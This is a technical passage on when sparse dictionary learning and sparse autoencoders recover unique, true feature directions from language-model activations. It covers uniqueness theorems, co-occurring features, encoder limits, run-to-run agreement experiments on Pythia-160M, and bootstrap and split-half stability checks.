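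|cᵢ| ≤ μ(p − 1)|cᵢ|, so p ≥ 1 + 1/μ.

The spark is therefore at least 1 + 1/μ, and codes are unique whenever k < (1 + 1/μ)/2. In the plane example, μ is 0.71 and the limit is 1.21, which correctly allows only k = 1. *Optimally sparse representation in general (nonorthogonal) dictionaries via ℓ1 minimization* (Donoho and Elad, 2003) extended the study of sparsest codes from dictionaries made of two orthonormal bases to general dictionaries.

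The coherence bound is much too strict for large dictionaries. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, trained autoencoders with 4,096 latents and k = 80 on the language model Gemma-2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions. Any 4,096 directions in that space include a pair with an absolute cosine of at least 0.0138. The coherence bound can therefore guarantee unique codes for at most 36 active latents, while a typical dictionary of this size has unique codes up to k = 1,152. The codes at k = 80 may well be unique, although the coherence bound cannot prove it.

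The *restricted isometry property* is a condition on groups of directions rather than pairs. A dictionary has the property of order k with distortion δ if

(1 − δ)‖c‖² ≤ ‖Dc‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖c‖²

for every code c with at most k non-zero entries, so it roughly preserves the length of sparse codes. If the property holds at order 2k with any δ below 1, no non-zero code with 2k or fewer entries maps to zero, and the spark exceeds 2k. A stricter limit on δ also makes the codes easy to find. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, cites the theorem that if δ < 1/√2 at order 2k, every code with at most k non-zero entries has the smallest L1 norm of all codes for the same activation. One can then find it by convex optimisation instead of trying every possible support. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. The plane example has δ exactly equal to 1/√2 at order 2, so the theorem does not cover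 it, yet minimising the L1 norm still recovers every code with a single non-zero entry.

Random directions have the restricted isometry property with high probability if the number of dimensions is at least a constant times k log(m/k), where m is the number of directions and k is the number of active features. Shi and colleagues contrast this with reading features through a single linear map, which needs a number of dimensions nearly quadratic in k. For 80 active features out of 4,096, ignoring constants, the first requirement is a few hundred dimensions and the second is 6,400. A sparse autoencoder's single-pass encoder does not solve the optimisation problem, so the more favourable guarantee does not automatically apply to it.

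### Learning the dictionary

When the dictionary is also unknown, its size must be limited. Otherwise, a dictionary with one direction per activation would reconstruct any dataset with a single non-zero entry per code. *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* (Hillar and Sommer, 2011) defines a dataset as having a unique sparse coding if every other dictionary of the same size that reconstructs it with at most k non-zero entries per code differs from the true one only in the order and scale of its directions.

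With k = 1, every activation lies on one of m lines, one for each feature. One sample per line is enough to identify the directions, because any other dictionary of m directions that fits the samples with k = 1 must also have one direction on each line. With k = 2, each activation lies in a plane spanned by two features, and the two directions can't be determined from that plane alone. If features 1 and 2 are active together on some inputs and features 1 and 3 on others, the two planes intersect in a line, which gives the direction of feature 1.

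The proof for general k has two steps. The first shows that the supports of a competing dictionary must span the same k-dimensional subspaces as the true supports. With m features, the competing dictionary has C(m, k) possible supports, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the m features. If more than (k − 1)C(m, k) samples come from one true support, at least k of them must share a support in the competing dictionary. If those k activations are linearly independent, the two supports span the same k-dimensional subspace. The second step intersects these subspaces. When the spark exceeds 2k, the subspaces of two supports intersect only in the span of their shared features. Repeated intersection reduces the dimension one step at a time from k to 1, which leaves the lines spanned by individual features.

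Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein (2006) proved the first general theorem of this kind in *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries*. As Hillar and Sommer restate it, every code must have exactly k non-zero entries, and every possible support must occur at least k + 1 times. Any k + 1 codes with the same support must span k dimensions, and any k + 1 codes with different supports must span k + 1. The theorem also assumes that the competing dictionary and its codes meet these conditions, and that the competing dictionary's spark exceeds 2k. Nobody can check these assumptions about the competing dictionary in advance. Hillar and Sommer removed all of them except its size and sparsity. Any method that reconstructs enough such data with k non-zero entries per code must therefore have found the true dictionary.

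Garfinkle and Hillar then showed that most of the supports are unnecessary. Their main condition, the singleton intersection property, is that the supports containing a given feature share only that feature. Arranging the features in a circle and using each run of k neighbours as a support satisfies this condition with only m supports. The table shows how many samples each theorem requires for 100 features with 5 active at a time.

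| Theorem | Supports that must occur | Sufficient samples |
|---|---|---|
| Aharon and colleagues | all 75 million | 450 million |
| Hillar and Sommer, random coefficients | all 75 million | 450 million |
| Hillar and Sommer, one set of codes for every dictionary | all 75 million | 3 × 10¹⁶ |
| Garfinkle and Hillar, neighbours in a circle | 100 | 3 × 10¹⁰ |

For 4,096 features with 80 active at a time, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ possible supports, so no dataset could satisfy the first three theorems. Garfinkle and Hillar's condition on supports is far more realistic, although their sample count still contains the factor C(m, k) from the first step of the proof. In their simulations with small sets of supports, a small fraction of that count was nearly always enough. Dictionaries with no more directions than dimensions need far fewer samples. According to *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary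 Learning*, the number needed can grow in proportion to the number of directions if a fixed share of the coefficients is zero and the samples are well spread.

Features can co-occur heavily and still satisfy the singleton intersection property. In one of Garfinkle and Hillar's constructions, 100 features form a 10 × 10 grid, and each input activates either a whole row or a whole column. Every feature fires with nine others, and there are only 20 supports. Each row shares exactly one feature with each column, so the data determine every direction as long as the strengths vary enough within each row and column.

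The same theorem also covers noisy data, where the error in the recovered directions grows at most in proportion to the noise. The spark condition need only hold for combinations of features that occur in the data. If the dictionary is too large, it is still guaranteed to contain some of the true directions. If each feature belongs to r supports, each surplus direction reduces the guaranteed number by r − 1. In the grid, r is 2, so a dictionary of 105 directions must contain at least 95 of the 100 true ones. In the circle with k = 5, r is 5, and the guaranteed number for a dictionary of the same size is only 80. Garfinkle and Hillar stress that all of their conditions are sufficient and that the necessary ones are still unknown.

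Hillar and Sommer describe an experiment on natural images that fits the theory. Sparse dictionaries trained on small image patches typically learn short edges at various positions and angles. When researchers compressed the patches to half their size with a random matrix before training, the learned directions looked like noise. But correlating the resulting codes with the original patches recovered the edges, so the compression had preserved the codes. A direction that looks meaningless can therefore belong to a correctly recovered dictionary.

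### Whether training finds the unique dictionary

A uniqueness theorem concerns the best solution, which training may not reach. Wang, Quach and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 100 random directions in 80 dimensions, 5 active at a time, and 100,000 samples. An ordinary TopK autoencoder recovered the directions poorly, with an average cosine of 0.48 between learned and true directions after the best one-to-one matching. Their variant, which trains the latents in a fixed order of importance, reached 0.81 and had less than a third of the reconstruction error. Because the data contained no noise, the true dictionary with the correct codes would have had no error, so the ordinary autoencoder had not found an equally good alternative. Either the optimiser stopped too early or the encoder could not compute the codes.

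Other theorems concern whether the true dictionary is at least a local minimum of the training objective, so that small changes to it only make the objective worse. Schnass studies this for K-SVD, a classical dictionary learning algorithm, in *On the Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionaries via the Minimisation Principle Underlying K-SVD*. The analysis assumes that the directions form a tight frame, meaning they are spread so evenly that uncorrelated features with equal variance produce the same variance in every direction. The earlier three directions, 120 degrees apart in a plane, form a tight frame. The analysis also assumes that the coefficients come from a symmetric distribution, which treats all features and both signs alike. This excludes data in which some pairs of features co-occur more often than others, as well as the non-negative codes of most sparse autoencoders.

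### Features that always fire together

Suppose that whenever one feature has strength z, a second has strength rz, with the same r on every input. With directions a₁ and a₂, their joint contribution is

za₁ + rza₂ = z(a₁ + ra₂).

Only the sum a₁ + ra₂ appears in the data. Adding any vector v to a₁ and subtracting v/r from a₂ leaves every activation unchanged, so the data determine neither direction.

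If two concepts with directions a₁ and a₂ always occur together, with coefficients z and rz, a dictionary can replace the pair with a single direction along the sum a₁ + ra₂. This removes one direction from the dictionary and one non-zero entry from the code whenever the pair is active. It also lowers the L1 penalty from z(1 + r) to z‖a₁ + ra₂‖, because the length of a sum is smaller than the sum of the lengths unless the vectors point the same way. The merged direction is therefore better on all three measures, and the data may determine it uniquely. Separately trained dictionaries can then learn exactly the same direction even though it represents neither concept.

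No input separates this pair of features, whereas in the grid, other inputs separate any two features that share a row. Every support that contains the first feature also contains the second, so the intersection of these supports is {1, 2} instead of {1}, and the singleton intersection property fails.

If the two features always fire together but their relative strength varies, intersecting the supports still yields only the plane of a₁ and a₂. Minimizing the number of non-zero entries does not identify the directions within that plane, since any two non-parallel directions in it reconstruct the data with two entries. An L1 penalty with non-negative codes does select a pair, the two directions that enclose the data most tightly. Suppose that the features are perpendicular and neither is ever more than twice as strong as the other. The tightest pair then lies along (2, 1) and (1, 2), so the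 penalty selects a unique but incorrect pair, with each direction 27 degrees from a feature. For an input with both features at strength 1, the L1 penalty is 1.49 with this pair and 2 with the true directions.

### Frequent but incomplete co-occurrence

If each feature sometimes fires without the other, the singleton intersection property can hold again, however rare those inputs are. In principle, enough data then determine both directions. But if a feature fires alone on only one input in a million, collecting even a few such samples takes millions of inputs. Noise is a further problem when the strengths of two features stay close to a fixed proportion, because the samples then barely spread out within their plane and the constant in Garfinkle and Hillar's error bound becomes very large.

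Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, shows which co-occurring latents can persist in an optimal dictionary. The analysis adapts a local-optimality condition by Rémi Gribonval and Karin Schnass to non-negative codes with an L1 penalty, and it makes no assumption about how the data arose. For two latents whose directions are at an angle θ, take the inputs on which the first is silent. On these inputs, compute

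(c₂ − c̄₂)/c̄₂,

where c₂ is the second latent's coefficient and c̄₂ is its average over all inputs. If the second latent is sometimes silent, a local optimum requires −cos θ to lie between the smallest and largest of these values, and the same must hold with the two latents exchanged.

In the earlier example, "this text is in French" and "this text mentions France" are each active on 10 per cent of inputs, and both are active on 5 per cent. When the first is inactive, the second is sometimes 0 and sometimes 1, so the expression ranges from −1 to 9. This range includes every possible value of −cos θ, so the two can remain separate at any angle. The condition is stricter for latents that are never inactive together. If the second always has at least half its average strength when the first is inactive, the expression is at least −0.5, and the directions must be at least 60 degrees apart. If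 the second is active only when the first is, the expression is always −1. That would require cos θ = 1, so two distinct latents cannot satisfy the condition.

For any two optimal latents, each therefore sometimes fires while the other is inactive. Frequent co-occurrence does much less harm than one latent firing only when the other does. Dorrell trained dictionaries with two latents on artificial data and found that they kept the features separate only where the condition held. Latents in real sparse autoencoders also satisfied the condition on their training data, but increasingly failed it on datasets less similar to that data. The condition thus describes how latents must fit the training data, and a concept that always appears with another there may appear without it elsewhere.

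Being a local minimum does not make a dictionary the best one. Let two perpendicular features have strength 1. They fire together with probability q, and each fires alone with probability s. If coefficients may be negative, rotating the two directions by an angle φ of up to 45 degrees gives an average L1 penalty of

2(q + s)cos φ + 2s sin φ.

This curve rises from φ = 0 and later falls towards 45 degrees, so both ends are local minima. The true directions are at φ = 0, and the sum and difference of the two features are at 45 degrees. The sum and difference have the lower penalty when q > 1.41s, that is, when the features share more than 59 per cent of their occurrences. French text and mentions of France share half of theirs, so the true directions have a slightly lower penalty, 0.200 against 0.212. If the two features fired together on 8 per cent of inputs and each alone on 2 per cent, the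 sum and difference would have the lower penalty, 0.170 against 0.200. The curve would then peak at 11 degrees, and an optimiser that started beyond that angle would converge to the sum and difference.

Requiring non-negative codes rules out this particular pair, because the second feature on its own would need a negative coefficient. With this constraint, if two latents must reconstruct the data exactly, the true directions give the lowest L1 penalty, however rarely the features fire alone. Adding a third latent with direction (a₁ + a₂)/√2 gives the dictionary from the plane example, in which the point (1, 1) has two codes. The L1 penalty at that point is 1.41 using only the new latent and 2 using the original two. The third latent therefore lowers the average penalty whenever the features sometimes co-occur, even if they are independent.

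These calculations cover two features at a time and assume exact reconstruction, but a sparse autoencoder learns thousands of correlated features at once and accepts some error. Levine lists that general case as an open problem. The goal is to determine, for a given coherence, sparsity, sample size and pattern of co-occurrence, when every best solution recovers the true directions and when it merges some of them.

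## Theory of trained autoencoders: what the training objective recovers

The uniqueness theorems for sparse dictionaries apply to any method that reconstructs enough data exactly with k active directions. Sparse autoencoders fall outside that setting because the encoder computes each code in a single pass, most variants forbid negative coefficients, the reconstruction is never exact, and training minimises an average loss that may be lowest for a dictionary other than the true one. Since 2025, several groups have analysed the autoencoder and its loss directly. Their guarantees of recovery or agreement all require conditions that real activations probably don't meet.

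### What a single-pass encoder cannot compute

The three feature directions a₁, a₂ and a₃ lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and divide it into three sectors. If at most two features are active at once, with positive strengths, every activation has exactly one non-negative code with at most two nonzero entries. A solver that works on one activation at a time can find this code, but a single-pass encoder cannot always find it. To read the first feature correctly when the second is also active, the first latent's encoder row w must satisfy w·a₁ = 1 and w·a₂ = 0. But a₃ = −a₁ − a₂, so w·a₃ = −1. Whenever the first and third features are active together, the latent therefore subtracts the strength of the third from that of the first.

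The *amortisation gap* is the difference between the code an encoder computes and the best code for the same dictionary. Repeatedly encoding what the reconstruction missed and adding the result to the code can narrow this gap. For example, if the first two features have strengths 1 and 0.6, and the encoder rows are the feature directions, one pass gives 0.70 and 0.10, two give 0.75 and 0.45, and five give 0.98 and 0.57. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) use a learned version of this procedure that Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun proposed in 2010.

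Because ReLU and TopK codes are non-negative, a latent can add its direction but never subtract it, so a feature that takes both signs needs two latents with opposite directions. Nelson and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that trained dictionaries often contain such pairs. Two opposite directions are linearly dependent, so the dictionary's spark drops to 2 and the classical theorems no longer guarantee uniqueness, even for k = 1. The non-negative codes may still be unique, but proving it requires other arguments.

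### Recovery when features almost never overlap

*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies an autoencoder without offsets whose decoder is the transpose of its encoder. The features are independent, each is zero with probability S, and the loss is the reconstruction error alone. The paper's first theorem applies to features that overlap in opposite pairs or in polygons such as the triangle above. It shows that the true feature directions minimise the loss when there are at least as many latents as features.

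An autoencoder that has the true feature directions can still return the wrong codes. In one example, the first feature has a dimension to itself, while the second and third point in opposite directions along another. Strengths of 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8 produce the activation (0.5, 0.2), and the autoencoder returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The second feature's strength has dropped from 1.0 to 0.2, which Cui and colleagues call *feature shrinking*, so the strongest feature now looks weaker than the first. In *feature vanishing*, a feature that is present gets a code of 0. For three features spaced evenly in a triangle, strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 give the code 0.3, 0 and 0.

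The autoencoder causes only part of this loss. Equal strengths on the triangle's three directions cancel, so no method can distinguish strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 from 0.4, 0.2 and 0. The autoencoder causes the further drop to 0.3, 0 and 0, which is called the amortisation gap.

The triangle also casts doubt on the theorem. When two of its features are active at strength 1, the three true latents reconstruct the activation at only half its length. Four latents, pointing in both directions along two perpendicular axes, reconstruct every point in the plane exactly, however the axes are rotated. The theorem as stated allows a fourth latent, so for polygons it appears to need a further condition that limits the co-occurrence of features.

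Full recovery requires S to approach 1, so that nearly every activation that contains any feature contains only one. Cui and colleagues prove that, in this limit, the true dictionary is optimal and the codes are exact if no two feature directions have a positive cosine. This optimum is also unique if the number of latents equals the number of features.

Real activations almost certainly break both conditions. With 1,000 features, if 99 per cent of the inputs with any active feature have exactly one, the average number of active features must be about 0.02, and 98 per cent of inputs have none. Autoencoders for language models typically use dozens of latents on every input. The condition on cosines also limits the number of features, because a d-dimensional space holds at most 2d directions if no pair has a positive cosine. The limit is 1,536 for the 768-dimensional activations of Pythia-160M,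 and dictionaries for that model are often larger.

Cui and colleagues trace the failure to the loss, which measures errors in the activation instead of errors in the feature strengths. In the shrinking example the reconstruction is perfect, but the squared error in the strengths is 0.8² + 0.8² = 1.28. They propose weighting the reconstruction error separately for each coordinate of the activation, with smaller weights where more features overlap, and report that this makes the latents easier to interpret. Reweighting may help training find better directions, but it can't restore strengths that have cancelled. It also assumes that some coordinates mix fewer features than others, which depends on the choice of axes, because after a rotation every coordinate may mix many features.

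### Zero loss without the true features

A transposed encoder is a strong restriction, since most autoencoders learn the encoder and the decoder separately. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, analyse the general case. Their framework also includes transcoders, which predict the output of a network component from its input, and crosscoders, which reconstruct several sets of activations at once. They replace the loss of an autoencoder by a sum over features that occur alone,

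M₁‖a₁ − D S(Wa₁)‖² + … + Mₘ‖aₘ − D S(Waₘ)‖²,

where S is the sparsifier and each weight Mⱼ reflects how often and how strongly feature j occurs by itself.

The sparsifier acts linearly within any region where the set of features that activate each latent stays fixed. In such a region, the loss is convex in either the encoder or the decoder when the other is held constant. Tang and colleagues call this structure *piecewise biconvex*. It allows existing optimisation methods to be used, but it does not make the solution unique.

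The loss is zero exactly when the autoencoder perfectly reconstructs every feature on its own, which doesn't require each latent to represent a single feature. For example, suppose two perpendicular features share two latents. One latent computes the first feature plus half of the second, and the other computes the second plus half of the first. A decoder that reverses the mixing reconstructs every activation exactly, including those with both features. But both latents respond to both features, and each dictionary direction lies 27 degrees from the nearest feature.

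This freedom depends on several latents being able to fire for a single feature. If the sparsifier permits only one active latent, the loss can be zero only if each feature has a dictionary direction parallel to it. The non-identifiability result therefore mostly concerns reconstruction without an effective sparsity constraint. It applies to TopK when k is larger than the number of features present.

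Tang and colleagues also identify poor solutions where training might stop. In their example, one latent fires for both of two perpendicular features and points halfway between them, while a second latent never fires. The loss is 1, although 0 is possible. Adjusting only the decoder does not reduce the loss, and neither does adjusting only the encoder, as long as the same features activate the same latents. They prove that such a solution exists for every division of the features among latents, provided that an encoder can produce the division and at least one latent receives two or more features. They explain absorption with a similar argument.

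Such a point is only a *partial* optimum, since changing the encoder and decoder together might still lower the loss. The theorem also does not establish how often gradient descent reaches one. In an experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, restarting latents that had stopped firing led to a lower final loss. This is consistent with training having been stuck, but it does not show that the restarted latents found true features.

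The simplified loss is the weakest part of the argument. It differs from the true loss by at most C(m(1 − S))², where C is the largest squared error on any input and m(1 − S) is the average number of active features. Once that average reaches 1, the bound is at least C, which is too large to be useful. Tang and colleagues list the assumptions of extreme sparsity and independent features among their limitations.

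Tang and colleagues' own benchmark lies outside this range. It has 1,000 independent features in 768 dimensions, with ten active on average. A TopK autoencoder with 16,000 latents still recovered 84.9 per cent of the features, counting a cosine above 0.95 as a success, while ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders recovered none. Recovery therefore does not require that only one feature be active at a time, at least when the features are independent. Adding *feature anchoring*, which ties some latents to directions that are already known, raised the TopK figure to 87.6 per cent among the unanchored features, a far smaller difference than the one between TopK and the other two sparsifiers.

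### Controlling how often a latent fires

*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) proves feature recovery for a particular training algorithm rather than for the minimum of a loss. The paper models each activation as a random sparse combination of unknown features. During training, the algorithm adjusts each latent's bias, the learned offset that acts as its firing threshold, so that the latent fires rarely but doesn't stop firing altogether.

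A small example shows why the threshold matters. Suppose two perpendicular features, a₁ and a₂, have strength 1 and are each independently active on 5 per cent of inputs, and a latent starts at 0.8a₁ + 0.6a₂. With a threshold of 0.5 the latent fires for either feature, but with a threshold of 0.7 it fires only when a₁ is present. The inputs that activate it at the higher threshold average a₁ + 0.05a₂, which is about 3 degrees from a₁. An update towards that average nearly removes a₂ from the latent.

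Chen and colleagues prove that their algorithm recovers all the true features when the data follow the model and certain conditions hold, mainly on how often the latents fire, the balance between features, and the number of latents. The assumption that real activations are most likely to violate is that features combine sparsely and at random. If the second feature were present half the time that the first was, as mentions of France accompany French text in the earlier example, the average in the calculation above would be a₁ + 0.5a₂, which is 27 degrees from the first feature however well the threshold works.

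Chen and colleagues test a variant called Group Bias Adaptation on language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They report that it matches the best trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, as TopK does, and that its features are as consistent between runs as those learned with an L1 penalty. The theorem would lead one to expect this consistency, but consistent features need not be the true ones.

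### What an optimal dictionary looks like on any data

Unlike the results so far, Dorrell's analysis, which gave the earlier condition on pairs of latents, does not assume that sparse features generated the data. It assigns each activation its best possible code, so it describes an ideal autoencoder with no amortisation gap. It also restricts what an optimal dictionary can leave out and how finely it divides the data.

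A concept can remain in the residual, the part of the activation that the dictionary fails to reconstruct, if it varies enough while each latent is inactive. If a missing concept instead occurs only when a certain latent fires, mixing the concept's direction into that latent improves the reconstruction without making the latent fire on any new input. An optimal dictionary must therefore use this form of hedging, even if the two directions are perpendicular.

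Adding latents does not bring the optimum closer to the true features. The earlier example, in which a third latent between two features lowered the L1 penalty, extends to any activation that uses several latents. With enough latents, there is an optimal solution that gives each activation its own latent, except that activations on the same ray from the decoder's offset can share one and those very close to the offset need none. Dorrell trained a dictionary of 30 latents on artificial cross-shaped data, and only four became active, one for each arm.

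The same reasoning explains pairs of opposite latents. A one-dimensional variable needs only one latent if it stays at its minimum on more than half of the inputs, but needs two pointing in opposite directions if it is active more often. Dorrell cites a study of the language model Gemma 2 in which latents that fired on 10 to 50 per cent of inputs formed such pairs. The pairs disappeared when the autoencoder could use negative coefficients. Two opposite latents may therefore represent the two halves of one variable, so an analyst who names them separately could count one concept twice.

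The assumption most likely to fail here is optimality, since a real encoder neither computes the best codes nor trains to convergence. For an autoencoder on GPT-2 small, Dorrell found no violations of the condition among about 14 million pairs of latents on the training data, which suggests that the departure from optimality is small in that respect. But the condition is only necessary, so a dictionary that satisfies it may still be wrong.

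### When two autoencoders must agree

Nelson and colleagues ask when two autoencoders trained separately on the same data must agree, leaving aside whether their latents match true features. They call an autoencoder nearly identifiable if, with infinite data, separately trained copies have the same dictionaries and codes up to small errors, after reordering the latents and flipping signs. This statistical property can hold even if there are no true features.

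Their Theorem 3.2 shows that two autoencoders whose dictionaries agree may still produce different codes. For example, a dictionary could contain the two axes of a plane and the directions (2, 1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5. The point (1, 1) is the sum of the axes with coefficients of 1, and also the sum of the other two directions with coefficients of about 0.75. Both codes use two latents and reconstruct the point exactly. Two autoencoders with this dictionary could therefore activate entirely different latents for the same input.

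The theorem extends the example to any k ≥ 2, as long as the activation space has at least k dimensions and the dictionary has at least k + 2 directions. Under these conditions, there is a dictionary for which, given any continuous encoder, another encoder is equally accurate but activates different latents on some inputs. The proof uses a dictionary whose directions all lie in a k-dimensional subspace, which is unlikely for a trained dictionary. It therefore shows that the failure is possible, but not how common it is.

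To exclude such dictionaries, Nelson and colleagues adapt the restricted isometry property, which limits how much a dictionary may distort the length of sparse codes. Checking this property for every possible combination of latents is infeasible, so their *approximate restricted isometry property* requires the same inequality, with distortion δ below 1, only for the combined set of latents that two actual inputs activate. Its guarantees hold only for the distribution those inputs come from.

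Let Dₛ contain only the directions of the latents that one such pair activates. The eigenvalues of DₛᵀDₛ measure how well the condition holds. If they are λ₁ to λₛ for s latents, the score is

((λ₁ − 1)² + … + (λₛ − 1)²) / s.

For perpendicular directions, the eigenvalues are all 1 and the score is 0. For two directions with cosine μ, the eigenvalues are 1 + μ and 1 − μ, so the score is μ². For larger groups, the score is the sum of a latent's squared cosines with the others, averaged over the latents. For each input, Nelson and colleagues compute the score only over the 2k latents with the largest values before sparsification, since these are the most likely to interfere with one another. They also use the score as a penalty during training.

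For 80 random directions in 768 dimensions, the expected score is 79/768, or about 0.10. A TopK dictionary for Pythia-160M with k = 40 scored 0.183, so latents that compete for the same input overlap more than random directions would. The penalty lowered the score to 0.114. However, a low average doesn't rule out a serious failure. If 80 latents were all perpendicular except for one duplicated direction, the score would be only 0.025, but δ would be 1 and coefficients could shift freely between the two duplicates.

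Theorem 3.6 states that two autoencoders nearly agree if both satisfy the approximate restricted isometry property and three further conditions, along with some technical ones:

- Rich supports: for each latent, some two inputs have only that latent in common. This is the singleton intersection property again, applied to latents.
- Diverse codes: on inputs with the same support, the coefficients vary continuously and in all k dimensions.
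- Low error: neither autoencoder's reconstruction error exceeds a small bound ε on any input.

Like the classical proof, this one first matches the supports of the two autoencoders and then intersects their subspaces to pair individual latents. The codes must then agree as well. The disagreement approaches zero as ε does, with everything else held constant.

The second condition replaces a weaker assumption about diversity. After the paper was accepted, Nelson and colleagues began checking the proof in Lean, a language for machine-verified mathematics, and found that the weaker assumption was insufficient. They repaired the argument, but the machine-checked version still assumes part of the repaired step without proving it.

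Real activations most clearly violate the low-error condition. The bound on the error shrinks as √k and the overlap between latents grow. With k = 40 and activations of length 1, the error on every input must stay below about 0.007 even in the best case, where the latents are perpendicular. The autoencoders for Pythia-160M had average squared errors of 0.148 to 0.179, or errors of about 0.4, so the theorem offers no guarantee for them. The diversity condition may also fail, for instance where k latents describe a part of the data that has fewer than k degrees of freedom, though Nelson and colleagues consider such cases pathological.

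### Agreement on artificial and real activations

Nelson and colleagues tested whether these conditions still help in practice by comparing four variants, each adding one change to the previous one. AbsTopK keeps the k coefficients with the largest absolute values, so codes can be negative. The identifiable sparse autoencoder (iSAE) adds the penalty on overlapping latents. The full method, iSAE-ME, adds a five-step encoder.

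The artificial activations had 768 dimensions and came from 4,096 random directions with 40 active at a time, without noise. The real activations came from layer 12 of Pythia-160M. All autoencoders had 4,096 latents and k = 40. For each pair of training runs, the researchers matched latents one to one by cosine similarity and computed two measures. Dictionary agreement is the average absolute cosine between matched latents. Code overlap is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in either, averaged over inputs.

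An oracle test replaces the trained encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, which adds one latent at a time, choosing the one that best matches the part of the activation still unexplained. If the oracle's codes agree between runs while the encoder's do not, the encoder causes the disagreement.

| Data and method | Squared error | Dictionary agreement | Code overlap, encoder | Code overlap, oracle |
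|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.172 |
| Artificial, AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.914 |
| Artificial, iSAE | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.913 |
| Artificial, iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| Pythia-160M, TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
| Pythia-160M, AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
| Pythia-160M, iSAE | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.472 |
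| Pythia-160M, iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.343 |

On the artificial data, dictionary agreement rises from 0.606 with TopK to 0.999 with the full method. Most of that rise comes from allowing negative coefficients. The artificial features take both signs, so a TopK autoencoder would need 8,192 latents to represent them, but the one tested had only 4,096. The comparison therefore overstates how poorly TopK performs on data whose features are never negative.

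The AbsTopK results isolate the amortisation gap. The dictionaries agree well and the oracle's codes overlap by 0.914, but the encoder's codes overlap by only 0.487. The five-step encoder raises this overlap to 0.997. The penalty makes almost no difference here because random directions already overlap little. When the artificial directions form clusters, the penalty raises dictionary agreement from 0.804 to 0.843, and the full method reaches 0.932.

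The order changes on Pythia-160M, where AbsTopK has the highest dictionary agreement, at 0.873. Its code overlap means that two runs share roughly 31 of their 40 active latents, compared with about 23 for TopK. The full method reconstructs the activations best, but its dictionary agreement falls to 0.797, below TopK's 0.813. Results on the image model DINOv2 were similar, with agreement of 0.862 for AbsTopK and 0.807 for the full method.

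The oracle also does worse than the trained encoder on real activations, whichever variant learned the dictionary. Nelson and colleagues argue that an oracle should do at least as well as the encoder if the dictionary is well conditioned throughout. The penalty does raise the oracle's overlap from 0.398 to 0.472, even though the dictionaries agree slightly less. However, orthogonal matching pursuit is a greedy method, and an early wrong choice can lead it to a poor code, so not all of its failures come from the dictionary.

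These differences in stability hardly affected how well the latents detected labelled concepts, a common use for them. In a test on Pythia-160M, all four variants scored between 0.906 and 0.909.

Nelson and colleagues conclude that optimisation is the main remaining barrier. The five-step encoder's low error shows that it can represent better codes, so they infer that separate runs must be converging to different solutions. They add that the autoencoders may also be too small for the data.

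The results are just as compatible with real activations having many dictionaries that fit equally well at an error of 0.4, far above the level at which Theorem 3.6 guarantees agreement. On artificial data, the same architecture and training recipe found nearly the same dictionary every time, so the optimiser can find a unique solution when one exists, although real activations may be harder to optimise. Comparing the losses of runs that disagree would help to distinguish poor optimisation from the lack of a unique solution. If the runs with lower losses agreed with one another, a better optimiser should improve stability. If different dictionaries kept reaching the same low loss, the objective itself would not determine a unique dictionary.

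## Measures that detect a failure of separation

A method can fail to separate concepts by returning different directions on repeated runs, or by returning the same direction every time, one that mixes several concepts. Comparing runs reveals unstable directions, but detecting a stable mixture requires some independent knowledge of the features.

### The eigenvalue gap and the bootstrap

The Davis–Kahan theorem limits the error of a principal direction in terms of the eigenvalue gap and the error of the covariance matrix. Nobody knows the second quantity exactly, since that would require the true covariance matrix, but the *bootstrap* estimates it from the sample:

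1. Compute the covariance matrix Σ̂ of the activations from all the texts.
2. Draw the same number of texts at random with replacement, so that some occur several times and others not at all, and compute their covariance matrix Σ*.
3. Record the spectral norm ‖Σ* − Σ̂‖.
4. Repeat this a few hundred times and take a high percentile of the recorded norms as the error ε.

Drawing single activations instead of whole texts would treat activations from the same text as independent and make ε too small.

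Since each sample eigenvalue is off by at most ε, the true gap is at least the sample gap minus 2ε. If the earlier eigenvalues of 1.00, 0.95 and 0.15 come from a sample and ε is 0.05, the first two true eigenvalues may be equal, so there is no basis for naming either direction individually. The true gap between the second and third eigenvalues is at least 0.70, so the plane spanned by the first two sample directions is within about 8 degrees of the true plane.

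A direction may fail this test and still be stable, because the bound is a worst case. Passing the test shows stability only for texts like those in the sample, since resampling one collection does not test the effect of a different mix of genres. The bootstrap is also unreliable when the activations have about as many dimensions as there are independent samples.

### Split-half agreement

A split-half test measures how stable the directions themselves are. The analyst randomly divides the texts into two halves, runs PCA on the activations from each, and computes the absolute cosine between corresponding principal directions. The closer the cosine is to 1, the better the sample determines the direction. If two eigenvalues are close, the same two directions may come out in opposite order in the two halves. Comparing them by rank would then give a cosine near 0, so the analyst should first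 pair each direction with its closest counterpart.

Low agreement between halves can result from too little data. In the earlier spiked model, with 4,096 dimensions and a signal as strong as the noise, the directions estimated from two halves of 10,000 samples have a cosine of only about 0.10. The direction estimated from the full sample has a cosine of 0.65 with the true direction. This cosine is higher because the full sample has twice the data and because the split-half cosine combines the errors of two estimates. With a million samples, the split-half cosine rises to 0.98.

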